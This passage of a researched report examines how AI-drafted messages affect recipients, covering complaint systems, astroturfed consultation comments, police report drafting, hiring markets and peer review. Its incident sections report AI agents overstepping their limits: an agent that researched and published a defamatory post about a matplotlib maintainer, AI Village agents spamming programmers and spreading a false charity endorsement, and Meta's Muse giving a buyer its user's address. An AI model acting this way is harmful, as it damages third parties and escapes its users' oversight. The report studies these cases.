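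The gap of 9.4 percentage points could be misleading if people who use AI also tend to have stronger cases. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for local characteristics that would affect AI use without otherwise affecting the result of a complaint. They chose the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both measured before ChatGPT's release. Both predicted AI use, but neither had predicted relief before ChatGPT, which suggests that they did not influence companies' decisions in other ways.

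With this method, the study estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). It also found that people who adopted AI would otherwise have been less likely to succeed. The estimate could be wrong if something else changed in the same places at the same time, such as credit repair firms expanding in neighbourhoods with many AI users.

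Three experiments tested the effect of the writing itself. Participants imagined handling complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints without changing the facts. Editing raised the rating by about 0.31 points among 301 members of the public and by about 0.32 among 303 graduates who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, with 406 people who had also worked in finance, the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, and the rating rose by 0.17. That experiment used different complaints, so the comparison is rough, but part of the advantage in the first two may have come from length. If so, senders have a reason to write the long complaints that caseworkers dislike.

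Since the facts stayed the same, the better ratings came entirely from presentation. People with good claims and poor English should benefit. But polish may also help weak claims, and people who write without help may look worse by comparison. Shin and colleagues suggest that agencies check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, and that the CFPB build writing assistance into its own form.

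The complaint data end in March 2024, when AI-written complaints were still a minority and companies had little reason to discount them. Companies may start to discount polished complaints, as employers on Freelancer.com did with polished applications, although companies have a duty to respond to complaints. The study also could not tell how many people complained only because AI was available, and easier writing might help these people most.

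### Fees, page limits and other remedies

The UK's £250 charge falls on firms that file many cases for profit, so it is unlikely to deter poorer complainants the way a fee on everyone might. The Financial Ombudsman Service says that representatives now send complaints with better evidence and drop fewer of them. Nearly a third of their complaints were withdrawn or abandoned in the year before the fee, compared with 19% between April and December 2025. The charge does not discourage individuals from sending 50 pages of irrelevant law.

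Etherington recommends reasonable word or page limits, along with templates that direct people to the relevant facts. Limits reduce reading time without stopping anyone from complaining, and an AI assistant can help people stay within them. However, a short complaint could still cite an invented rule. Offices would also have to allow exceptions, because a complicated grievance may need more space.

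Other bodies try to influence how people write complaints. In *Using AI to write complaints*, Ombudsman Western Australia asks people to use their own words if they can and invites those who need help to phone. A call takes up staff time but lets the caseworker ask about missing facts straight away.

Hatcher (2026) explains in *President's statement* that the Fair Work Commission has proposed that people disclose any use of AI in their documents. When Curl asked a similar question, people soon stopped admitting that they had used AI. The commission is also trialling a measure that does not depend on honesty about AI. Staff contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and try to settle the dispute informally, which can spare the employer the work of answering a hopeless claim. Rose (2026) reports in *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* that a bill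 introduced in June 2026 would also let the commission decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims.

The CFPB has chosen to make complaining harder. It now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain. Its website has added pages of warnings, and users must identify themselves and attest that their complaint is true, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Identity checks could stop firms from filing in other people's names. The warnings may also put off people whose records contain a genuine error, which can lose them a job or a flat. About 5.1 million of the 6.6 million complaints in 2025 were about the three big credit bureaus, which pressed for the changes. A fall in complaints after the changes would not be enough to show that the CFPB had removed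 the bad ones.

### Comments on public consultations

An ombudsman judges each complaint separately, but an agency that consults the public may also take the number of comments as a sign of what people want. Mass-produced comments can therefore distort a decision even if staff have no trouble reading them.

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving tens of thousands of emails opposing it. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found from public records that more than 20,000 of the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. District staff confirmed this, and a public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, took credit for the campaign. Most items on the agency's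 agenda attract fewer than ten comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* The Los Angeles Times concluded that the comments "almost certainly" influenced the board.

When staff wrote to a sample of the supposed commenters, only five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages sent in their names. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who also denied sending anything. CiviClick denies that it sent emails without consent or used AI to fabricate them.

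Seven denials are enough to justify the investigation that the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) demands, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages lacked consent, because people who had never heard of the campaign had more reason to reply than people who had knowingly joined it. The denials also don't establish what AI contributed, since software can put a real person's name on a form letter without a language model. A model can, however, make thousands of letters look as if different people wrote them.

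Similar allegations have come up elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group emailed the board of the regional air agency through Speak4, another platform with AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of those emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In North Carolina, constituents told local officials they had not sent the messages about gas infrastructure that carried their names.

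Someone whose name appears on such a message without permission is a third party, although the recipient takes them for the sender. They lose control over what officials believe they think. Residents who did write to the agency are harmed too, because their comments count for less among thousands of others. A resident who asks a chatbot to help explain her own view causes neither harm. An agency could tell her comment from one sent without permission, without using an AI-text detector, by emailing each commenter and counting only confirmed comments, though some genuine commenters would miss the email.

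## Incidents in which a named person was accused or contacted

Evidence of how a message affects the person it names comes mainly from individual incidents rather than complaint totals. A few of these incidents left records detailed enough to follow minute by minute. A well-documented incident proves that a harm can happen and often shows how it came about, but the frequency of such harms is unknown because nobody counts the messages that caused no trouble. The known cases are also skewed toward those that attracted publicity. The best-known ones involve large accounting firms, prominent programmers and a YouTuber, all of whom could draw public attention to what happened. A false accusation against a property manager in a tenant's letter would probably leave no public record.

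### Invented scandals in a Senate submission

In 2023 the Australian Senate was holding an inquiry into the consulting industry, prompted by a tax scandal at PwC. Four accounting academics sent a submission that called for breaking up the "Big Four" accounting firms, including PwC, and regulating them more tightly. One of the academics, James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to research the submission, according to Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal*. Bard produced case studies of misconduct that had never happened.

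The submission accused KPMG of complicity in a "KPMG 7-Eleven wage theft scandal" that had supposedly led several partners to resign. Cyber Daily reported that the submission also accused KPMG of auditing the Commonwealth Bank during a financial scandal, although KPMG had never audited the bank. The submission made false accusations against Deloitte as well. Guthrie had started using Bard that week and did not check its output, according to Going Concern's *Academics Let AI Ruthlessly Slander Big 4 Firms*.

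Both accusations falsely linked KPMG to another real company, and the 7-Eleven wage scandal did happen. A quick check misses this kind of error, as it would a false statement about a genuine court case, because a search for 7-Eleven and unpaid wages returns many true results. KPMG could easily refute the claims because it knew which companies it had audited, but an individual accused of saying something in a private meeting would find that much harder.

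The Senate published the submission under parliamentary privilege, which generally protects such documents from defamation suits. According to *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI*, KPMG complained that the claims could affect the livelihoods of the more than 10,000 people who worked there, but the complaint did not report any lost work. The academics wrote to the Senate to apologise unreservedly, and The Guardian reported the apology in *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023). The false claims also hurt the academics' own cause. They were unnecessary to the argument for reform, and they gave the firms, which had been on the defensive throughout the inquiry, a legitimate grievance.

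### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

An error in a police report can do more damage than one in a Senate submission. Prosecutors read the report when they decide whether to charge someone, and officers reread it before they testify, sometimes many months later.

Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, writes first drafts of police reports. For *Cops are using AI to write reports*, Murphy and O'Brien (2024) interviewed a sergeant in Oklahoma City who was already using it. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the usual police format. The officer can edit the draft before swearing that it is true and submitting it (ACLU, 2024).

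The software leaves some gaps for the officer to fill. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a traffic stop, with bracketed instructions to insert the reason for giving a warning instead of a citation and any action taken after the recording ended. The brackets force the officer to attend to missing information that the software detects, but they don't mark false sentences that read smoothly.

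The ACLU cites customers who told the trade publication IPVM that Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy places, or when unrelated talk such as radio chatter broke in. The digital rights group EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage who pointed out that the software also misses anything an officer saw but did not mention aloud. Suppose two men are arguing when police arrive, and one shouts a threat while the other raises his hands. The recording contains only the threat. If the draft attributes it to the wrong man and the officer doesn't notice, that man has a sworn statement against him and may need the video to disprove it.

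Axon markets Draft One mainly as a way for officers to spend less time on paperwork. A preregistered randomised trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), compared officers who used Draft One with a control group at a police department in New Hampshire and found that they wrote reports no faster. Ian Adams, who led the trial, told KQED that he could not yet explain why, and warned against giving too much weight to one outcome in one agency. Anchorage's police also found no time savings. Officers may have used the time they saved typing to check the draft, which would be good for the people they write about, but the result is equally consistent with the tool being awkward to use.

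In a later study, researchers gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 senior officers who had spent an average of 22 years approving police reports. The officers did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI, according to the ACLU. This suggests that a supervisor will not read an AI-assisted report with extra care unless someone labels it. Measuring how often signed reports contain false statements would require comparing them with the video, because neither speed nor a supervisor's impression is a measure of accuracy.

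Utah and California have since passed laws requiring police to disclose when AI helped write a report. California's law, SB 524, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft. With disclosure alone, a defence lawyer knows to look for possible problems. The saved draft is more useful because the lawyer can compare it with the final version and ask the officer about sentences the software wrote and nobody changed.

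### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

Guthrie and the police officers all had a chance to read the text before it went out, but in February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a named person that, according to its operator, nobody had read beforehand.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He had closed a code change proposed by MJ Rathbun, an account run by an AI agent on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little oversight. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands the change is involved. The maintainers had also reserved this task to help beginners learn, and Shambaugh says he spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself.

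An AI agent researched Scott Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as fact.

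The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When the agent relayed a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be obnoxious or leak private information. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

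No one has independently confirmed this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent was publicly active for 59 hours without a break, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Its long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and typed them. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement uses curly ones. But the round-the-clock activity shows only that software was doing the work. The operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point during those 59 hours, and the public records would look the same.

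Some readers believed the attack, whoever was behind it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post without reading his account or the original discussion. The proportion is uncertain because it is only his impression. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

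Shambaugh has not described any lasting damage to his career, and he thinks he was unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. He expects later targets to be less prepared.

The agent apologised in the code discussion and in a new post, but did not take the attack down. The operator's only correction had been to tell it to "act more professional", and it ran for six more days after publishing the attack. Its GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. He had also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a record of what happened. The matplotlib maintainers later decided that the proposed speed-up was too fragile to be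 worth adding.

### Thank-you notes that recipients treated as spam

A message can be unwelcome even if it contains no accusation. In AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals in public. For Christmas week 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could, counting only those that recipients confirmed they appreciated.

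The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and educators, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the incident from the project's logs. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which reveals addresses that GitHub otherwise hides. About six minutes later, it had written and sent him six paragraphs of praise.

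Pike wrote that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop". Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, asked the agent to tell the others that spamming people is not kind. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an AI-written summary of the week that may contain errors, counts 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. The organisers had asked for evidence that people liked the emails, but the agents had carefully checked that each one was sent.

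Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and conceded that he should probably have done so sooner. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, which is surely true for any one recipient, since a thank-you note takes seconds to delete. But Pike objected to being thanked by a machine, and a more accurate or better-written email would have been no more welcome.

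Earlier emails from the project had contained false claims about a real charity, Heifer International. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Only Heifer answered, and it declined twice. One agent nevertheless told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and the claim grew as they repeated it, until they were telling other charities by email that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing false statements. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

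This is one of the few cases with a known total, but the share of false emails can't be applied to ordinary users' agents because the people running the experiment set open-ended goals and largely left the agents alone. Results also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, all truthful.

### When the assistant also presses send

Guthrie's submission shows that a human reader can miss an invented scandal, so human review doesn't guarantee accuracy. But a sender who reads a draft has a chance to find an error, or to calm down and decide against sending it. An approval step protects third parties only as long as the user is willing to keep it. The matplotlib agent had asked its operator what to do about maintainers' comments, and the operator told it to stop asking.

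An agent can also send a message that nobody decided to send. In the simple model, a tenant writes when the expected gain outweighs the effort of writing. The operator of the matplotlib agent decided only to start it and did not weigh gain against effort for each post or code change that followed. Most people who spent even ten minutes drafting the email to Rob Pike would have asked whether he wanted it.

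An agent can keep acting on its mistakes. If it saves a false statement to memory, it can base its next message on that statement, as happened with Heifer's supposed endorsement. Its attempts to correct an error can also create more work. Willison (2026) describes another experiment in which an agent, after making a mistake, often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. The agent also sent the police a faulty application, which they returned for revision.

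Recipients may not know whom to complain to. Pike's email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people were outraged because they thought Anthropic had sent it, although Anthropic had no part in the experiment. In the matplotlib case, the operator was anonymous and switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing. By contrast, the letter from the tenant with the broken boiler has her name and address on it, and the housing office can phone her to ask what she meant.

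Willison proposes that a human review anything an agent sends to outsiders. He first thought that AI Village should have cut off the agents' email accounts, but realised that this would not be enough because an agent with a web browser can sign up for a free account elsewhere. The organisers therefore also had to instruct the agents not to write to strangers.

### How Dots and Muse ask for approval

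By late 2026 the two best-known consumer agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, could deal with other people on a user's behalf. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. A dot can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. While the user is busy, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved, so he gained money he was owed and the publication received a bill it was expecting.

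Users define what a dot may do on its own and can add Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The system also runs a separate check before a dot acts. Whether someone reads an email before it is sent therefore depends partly on what the user has allowed. OpenAI is stricter about payments. ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November for some US subscribers, requires the user to pass a Face ID check for every purchase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026). That check protects the user's money, whereas an unwanted email mostly affects the person who receives it.

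Muse was involved in a disputed incident within days of its launch in September 2026. Matt Robb, a YouTuber, had asked it to handle the sale of an item on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots he posted, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a collection. The buyer came to the building and waited. Robb learned of the visit only when Muse told him afterwards. He then told Muse not to agree to any more collections without asking him. He said the episode had also ruined the sale, according to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*.

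David Singleton of Meta replied that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) points out that this reply did not explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots did not prove that Muse had exceeded its permissions. Both men could be right, because someone who agrees to let an agent "handle the sale" has arguably authorised everything a sale involves, including telling the buyer where to come, without picturing a stranger at the door. If that is what happened, Muse did ask for approval, but at a point when Robb could not tell what he was approving.

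An agent that asked for approval before sending each message would avoid this problem, but the reviews would take up much of the time it saves the user. As an invented example, suppose an agent sends 50 messages a day, and one contains an error that takes its recipient an hour to sort out. If the user spends 30 seconds reading each message and always catches the error, the reviews take 25 minutes and save the recipient 60. That saves 35 minutes overall, but the user loses 25 and has good reason to switch the approvals off, though some errors, like the one Robb describes, also hurt the user.

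A narrower rule would interrupt users less often. An agent could ask the user only before it writes to a stranger, gives out an address, or publishes or sends an accusation against someone. AI Village adopted a rule close to the first of these when it barred its agents from emailing anyone who had not already contacted them. That rule would have protected Pike, but not Robb, whose buyer was already in touch with Muse. Asking before giving out an address would have covered Robb's case if the request had included the address and the time of the visit.

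## Surveys and experiments on people who receive AI-written text

Shambaugh, Pike and Robb went public because something had gone visibly wrong, but most people who receive an AI-drafted message never post about it. To study the effects of such messages, researchers have surveyed office workers, followed hiring on Freelancer.com and shown AI-assisted text to readers who did not know its origin. Most of these studies measure what recipients think of the sender rather than how much time they lose, although ombudsmen and software maintainers complain mainly about lost time.

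### Polished but empty work

In August and September 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they spent 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. BetterUp puts the loss at $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people (10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12). Half of recipients thought the sender less capable afterwards, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy.

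BetterUp sells coaching to employers, and the same document recommends its product as the remedy, so the survey questions deserve a close look. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the main question, which asked people how much of the work they received from colleagues they believed was AI-generated and also unhelpful, poor or lacking in effort. Respondents had to guess whether AI was involved. The survey did not ask about bad work that colleagues had produced without AI, or about AI-assisted work that had been useful. Collins claims to have spent well over two hours a month fixing slop made by humans. Without a comparison to bad work produced without AI, the survey can't show whether AI has increased the amount of bad work or only changed how people produce it.

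The answers also vary with the wording. BetterUp says that 53% of employees admit to sending workslop at least some of the time. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports from the same research that 18% of people who use AI at work admitted sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality". The two-hour estimate is also uncertain, because BetterUp presents it as the time taken by one incident, while Collins, who saw the questionnaire, describes a question about the whole month. Few people record this time, and someone still annoyed about a bad slide deck may overestimate how long it took to deal with.

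Even if the hours are right, the $9 million figure overstates the loss to the organisation because it counts all of the recipient's time as lost. A second article, BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, gives a slightly different average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. So the sender avoided about an hour and a half of work and a colleague did it instead. That is unfair to the colleague, but the organisation lost only the 20 minutes, plus whatever time the sender spent on the AI version.

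The preprint *Workslop* reports a survey of 962 American desk workers, of whom 38% had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. These figures are so close to BetterUp's that the preprint may describe largely the same respondents, which makes it weak evidence of replication. Recipients spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with workslop. Averaged over all respondents, including the 62% who received none, that is 1.3 hours a month, less than 1% of a full-time worker's hours.

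Newer studies of programmers suggest that recipients spend even more time on AI-generated material. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of AI coding tools, 55% of 299 respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, spending a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. Over a month, that is about twice the preprint's figure, but it covers all suspected AI material, good or bad. The study also asked respondents how much time their own AI tool saved them, but those answers leave out the time colleagues spent on the output, so a company that counts only the savings will overestimate its gains.

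*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review proposed code changes. Of these, 77.8% reported an increase in the number of changes needing review since AI-written changes became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures rely on respondents' memory. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) comes closer to an objective measure because it uses GitHub's records. It found that changes submitted by bot accounts took longer to merge. Recipients can also use AI, and an AI reviewer made the process more efficient for changes submitted by people. However, time to merge doesn't show how long reviewers spent working, since a change can sit unopened for a week.

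### What a cover letter tells an employer

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, able applicants lose work to less able ones when written proposals stop conveying effort. They also studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. The site records what applicants and employers did, so the data do not depend on anyone's memory. The table compares applications before and after ChatGPT's release. Proposal text per job is the product of the first two rows.

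| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Proposal text per job | about 2,570 words | about 6,940 words |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applications from people never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Chance that an application succeeds (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
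| Share of jobs filled (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |

An employer who read everything would have had 2.7 times as much to read and been no more likely to hire, though few employers read everything because the site ranks applicants. Each applicant spent less time on an application, but on these averages the combined time of all applicants for one job rose from 43 minutes to about 68. AI was not the only change in those years, and the site may have attracted more job seekers for other reasons.

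No record shows how able each worker was, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it to work out who loses. They had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, five of them about how well it fitted the job. If a worker had sent almost the same text elsewhere, they set those five scores to zero. They measured effort by the time between opening the job advertisement and applying.

Galdin and Silbert then assumed, following the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, that able workers find it easier to write a well-tailored proposal. A weaker worker could write one too, but would find it less worthwhile. The records show how often each combination of price and effort led to a job. If workers had a realistic idea of those odds and chose what suited them best, their choices reveal roughly how able they were and the lowest price they would have accepted. Galdin and Silbert estimated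 from the employers' choices that an employer would pay $52 more for a worker one standard deviation more able.

The study's last step removed the proposals and let workers compete on price and on their visible records. Those records were a poor substitute, explaining only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tended to need slightly higher pay, so they did worse once price mattered more. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even after counting the time they saved by not writing proposals, and employers were better off by less than 1%. The main weakness is that no one tested the workers' coding, so "ability" means whatever best explains people's bids and effort under the model's assumptions.

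*Signaling in the Age of AI* studied the behavior of real employers on Freelancer.com. On 19 April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. The study compared them with members who lacked the button, using 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Access made letters more tailored, especially for people whose earlier letters had been the least tailored. It may also have raised the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, but that result did not hold in every check.

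Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the button, so people who had tailored their letters themselves benefited less from the effort. Employers paid more attention to work histories, and the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score strengthened by 22%. That shift helps established workers and hurts newcomers, who may be just as good but have no history to show. Some of these changes may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the button appeared. The comparison between members helps separate the button's effect on the letters from GPT-4's, but the 52% is a change over time in a market where anyone could use GPT-4.

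The study found no change in wages, hiring or completed jobs, but wages fell by 5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. The simulation removed all the information in proposals, whereas in the real market workers used the button to write 16.8% of letters and employers still gave some weight to tailoring. The data also end five months after the launch. Employers who had hired recently discounted tailored letters more than others did, so the effect may have grown as employers learned. Most workers sent the AI-written letter with little or no editing, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on revisions.

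### What readers infer about a writer

Employers on Freelancer.com could guess that many applicants were using AI, but a reader who doesn't suspect it may draw the wrong conclusions about the sender. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their views. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved.

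Readers rated the same writers as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (4.5 points) and less angry (3.7 points) when the writers used AI. They also found the paragraphs far more informative (23.4 points), assumed the writers had more education and higher incomes, and were much more likely to think them native English speakers. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

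Writers could correct AI text that made their views seem more extreme, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, although most said they did not want to seem more extreme. Neither warning them about the distortion nor instructing the model to preserve their stance helped. Having software pick the least distorted of several drafts cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers then liked the AI text less. These results fit the evidence from Guthrie's submission that a sender's review is a weak safeguard for other people, and the senders here had no reason to hurry.

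The distortion also affected readers' decisions and opinions. In one follow-up, 802 readers each received 20p and decided how much to entrust to a paragraph's author. On average, they entrusted 1.56p more to authors who had AI help. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than paragraphs written without AI. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer. The participants were all British, had little at stake and wrote only about politics, so the results may not carry over to complaints. If they do, a caseworker could mistake a frightened tenant with little English for a confident graduate and not think to offer her an interpreter.

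Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, found no gain in trust when AI altered the posts. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models refine them using four prompts. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three altered posts, all unlabelled. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and expected the altered posts to seem more trustworthy, but the difference was 0.016 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125).

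These results conflict less than they seem. Joos and colleagues' models polished finished posts by professionals, whereas many of the political paragraphs started from only a rating or a few bullet points. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changes the impression most when the original writing is weak. Where AI had changed it little, readers entrusted only 0.58p more to the author, or 2.9% of the 20p available. The top of the LinkedIn interval is 3.1% of that scale's range, so an effect of similar size could have gone undetected there, but one as large as the 1.56p average, nearly 8% of the range, would have shown up. The comparison is rough because handing over money and ticking a box are different kinds of trust.

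LinkedIn scores also varied by prompt, and were higher when the model was told to add a new idea than when it was told only to refine the post. The author had neither supplied nor checked that idea, and readers had no way to know this. There were only six original posts, so both the average score and the differences between prompts are weak evidence about LinkedIn as a whole.

Trust can fall when readers suspect AI. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI gave the altered posts lower ratings. They were probably poor judges, since the group as a whole recognised only 43% of altered posts and misjudged some of the originals. Joos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used AI to write their profiles, although humans had written all of them.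 A later experiment by other researchers found no significant effect of such labels, so the size of this loss of trust is uncertain. Where it occurs, it can affect people who never used AI. It may also explain why workslop recipients think so badly of senders when readers who are not told about the AI do not, because the workslop survey asked only about text that people had already judged to be both AI-generated and bad.

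### Peer reviews

Recipients have more at stake in peer review, where other researchers score and criticise a paper submitted to a conference and the result can affect a career. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The Pangram detector classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 meeting as AI-generated. This is an estimate of how many reviews AI wrote, so it could include reviewers who read the paper closely and had a chatbot write up their notes, as well as those who uploaded the paper and copied the answer.

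To compare AI-written and human reviews fairly, Abdulhai and colleagues chose about 9,000 papers that had one of each. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. (The study's abstract reports a difference of a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.) Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to discuss whether it would scale up. A language model sorted the comments into these categories, and it may have sorted human prose less accurately than machine prose. Reviewers who use AI may also be more lenient or less expert, so the gap may not be due to AI alone.

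Slightly generous scores can harm other authors, even if the recipients welcome them, because papers compete for places and the generosity is unevenly spread. Suppose every paper has four reviews and AI writes 21% of all reviews, distributed at random. About 39% of papers would then have no AI-written review, and about 20% would have two or more. Two such reviews raise a paper's average score by 0.15 points. That matters only near the borderline, where authors would lose out to a rival because of who happened to review each paper.

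Authors may lose more from the comments than from the scores. They have to answer criticisms, and a request to show that a method scales can mean weeks of new experiments, even if the reviewer doesn't care about the answer. They also submitted the paper to get an expert's opinion, and could have asked a chatbot themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure the hours authors spent or whether any decision changed.

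Another part of the study shows how even a careful reviewer's meaning could get lost. Three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. A model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. If that happened in a review, the paper's authors would spend their reply arguing against an opinion the reviewer did not hold.

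In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on AI more often wrote neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues instead came across as more extreme. The results may differ because those writers told the model what they thought, while the essay writers could let it decide what to argue. The essay writers also chose how much to use AI, and people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

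### Compared with recipients' complaints about load

Ombudsmen, court staff and curl's maintainers complain mostly about the volume and length of AI-written text and the work of checking it, but the experiments on readers largely leave out these problems. Röttger and colleagues told the models to keep their paragraphs short or the same length as the original. In the LinkedIn experiment, AI made posts 42% longer on average, yet only 26% of participants said length had influenced their judgement. Those participants were paid to read four short posts, whereas a caseworker with a 27-page letter about bin collection has to find out what the sender wants and whether any of the law cited is real.

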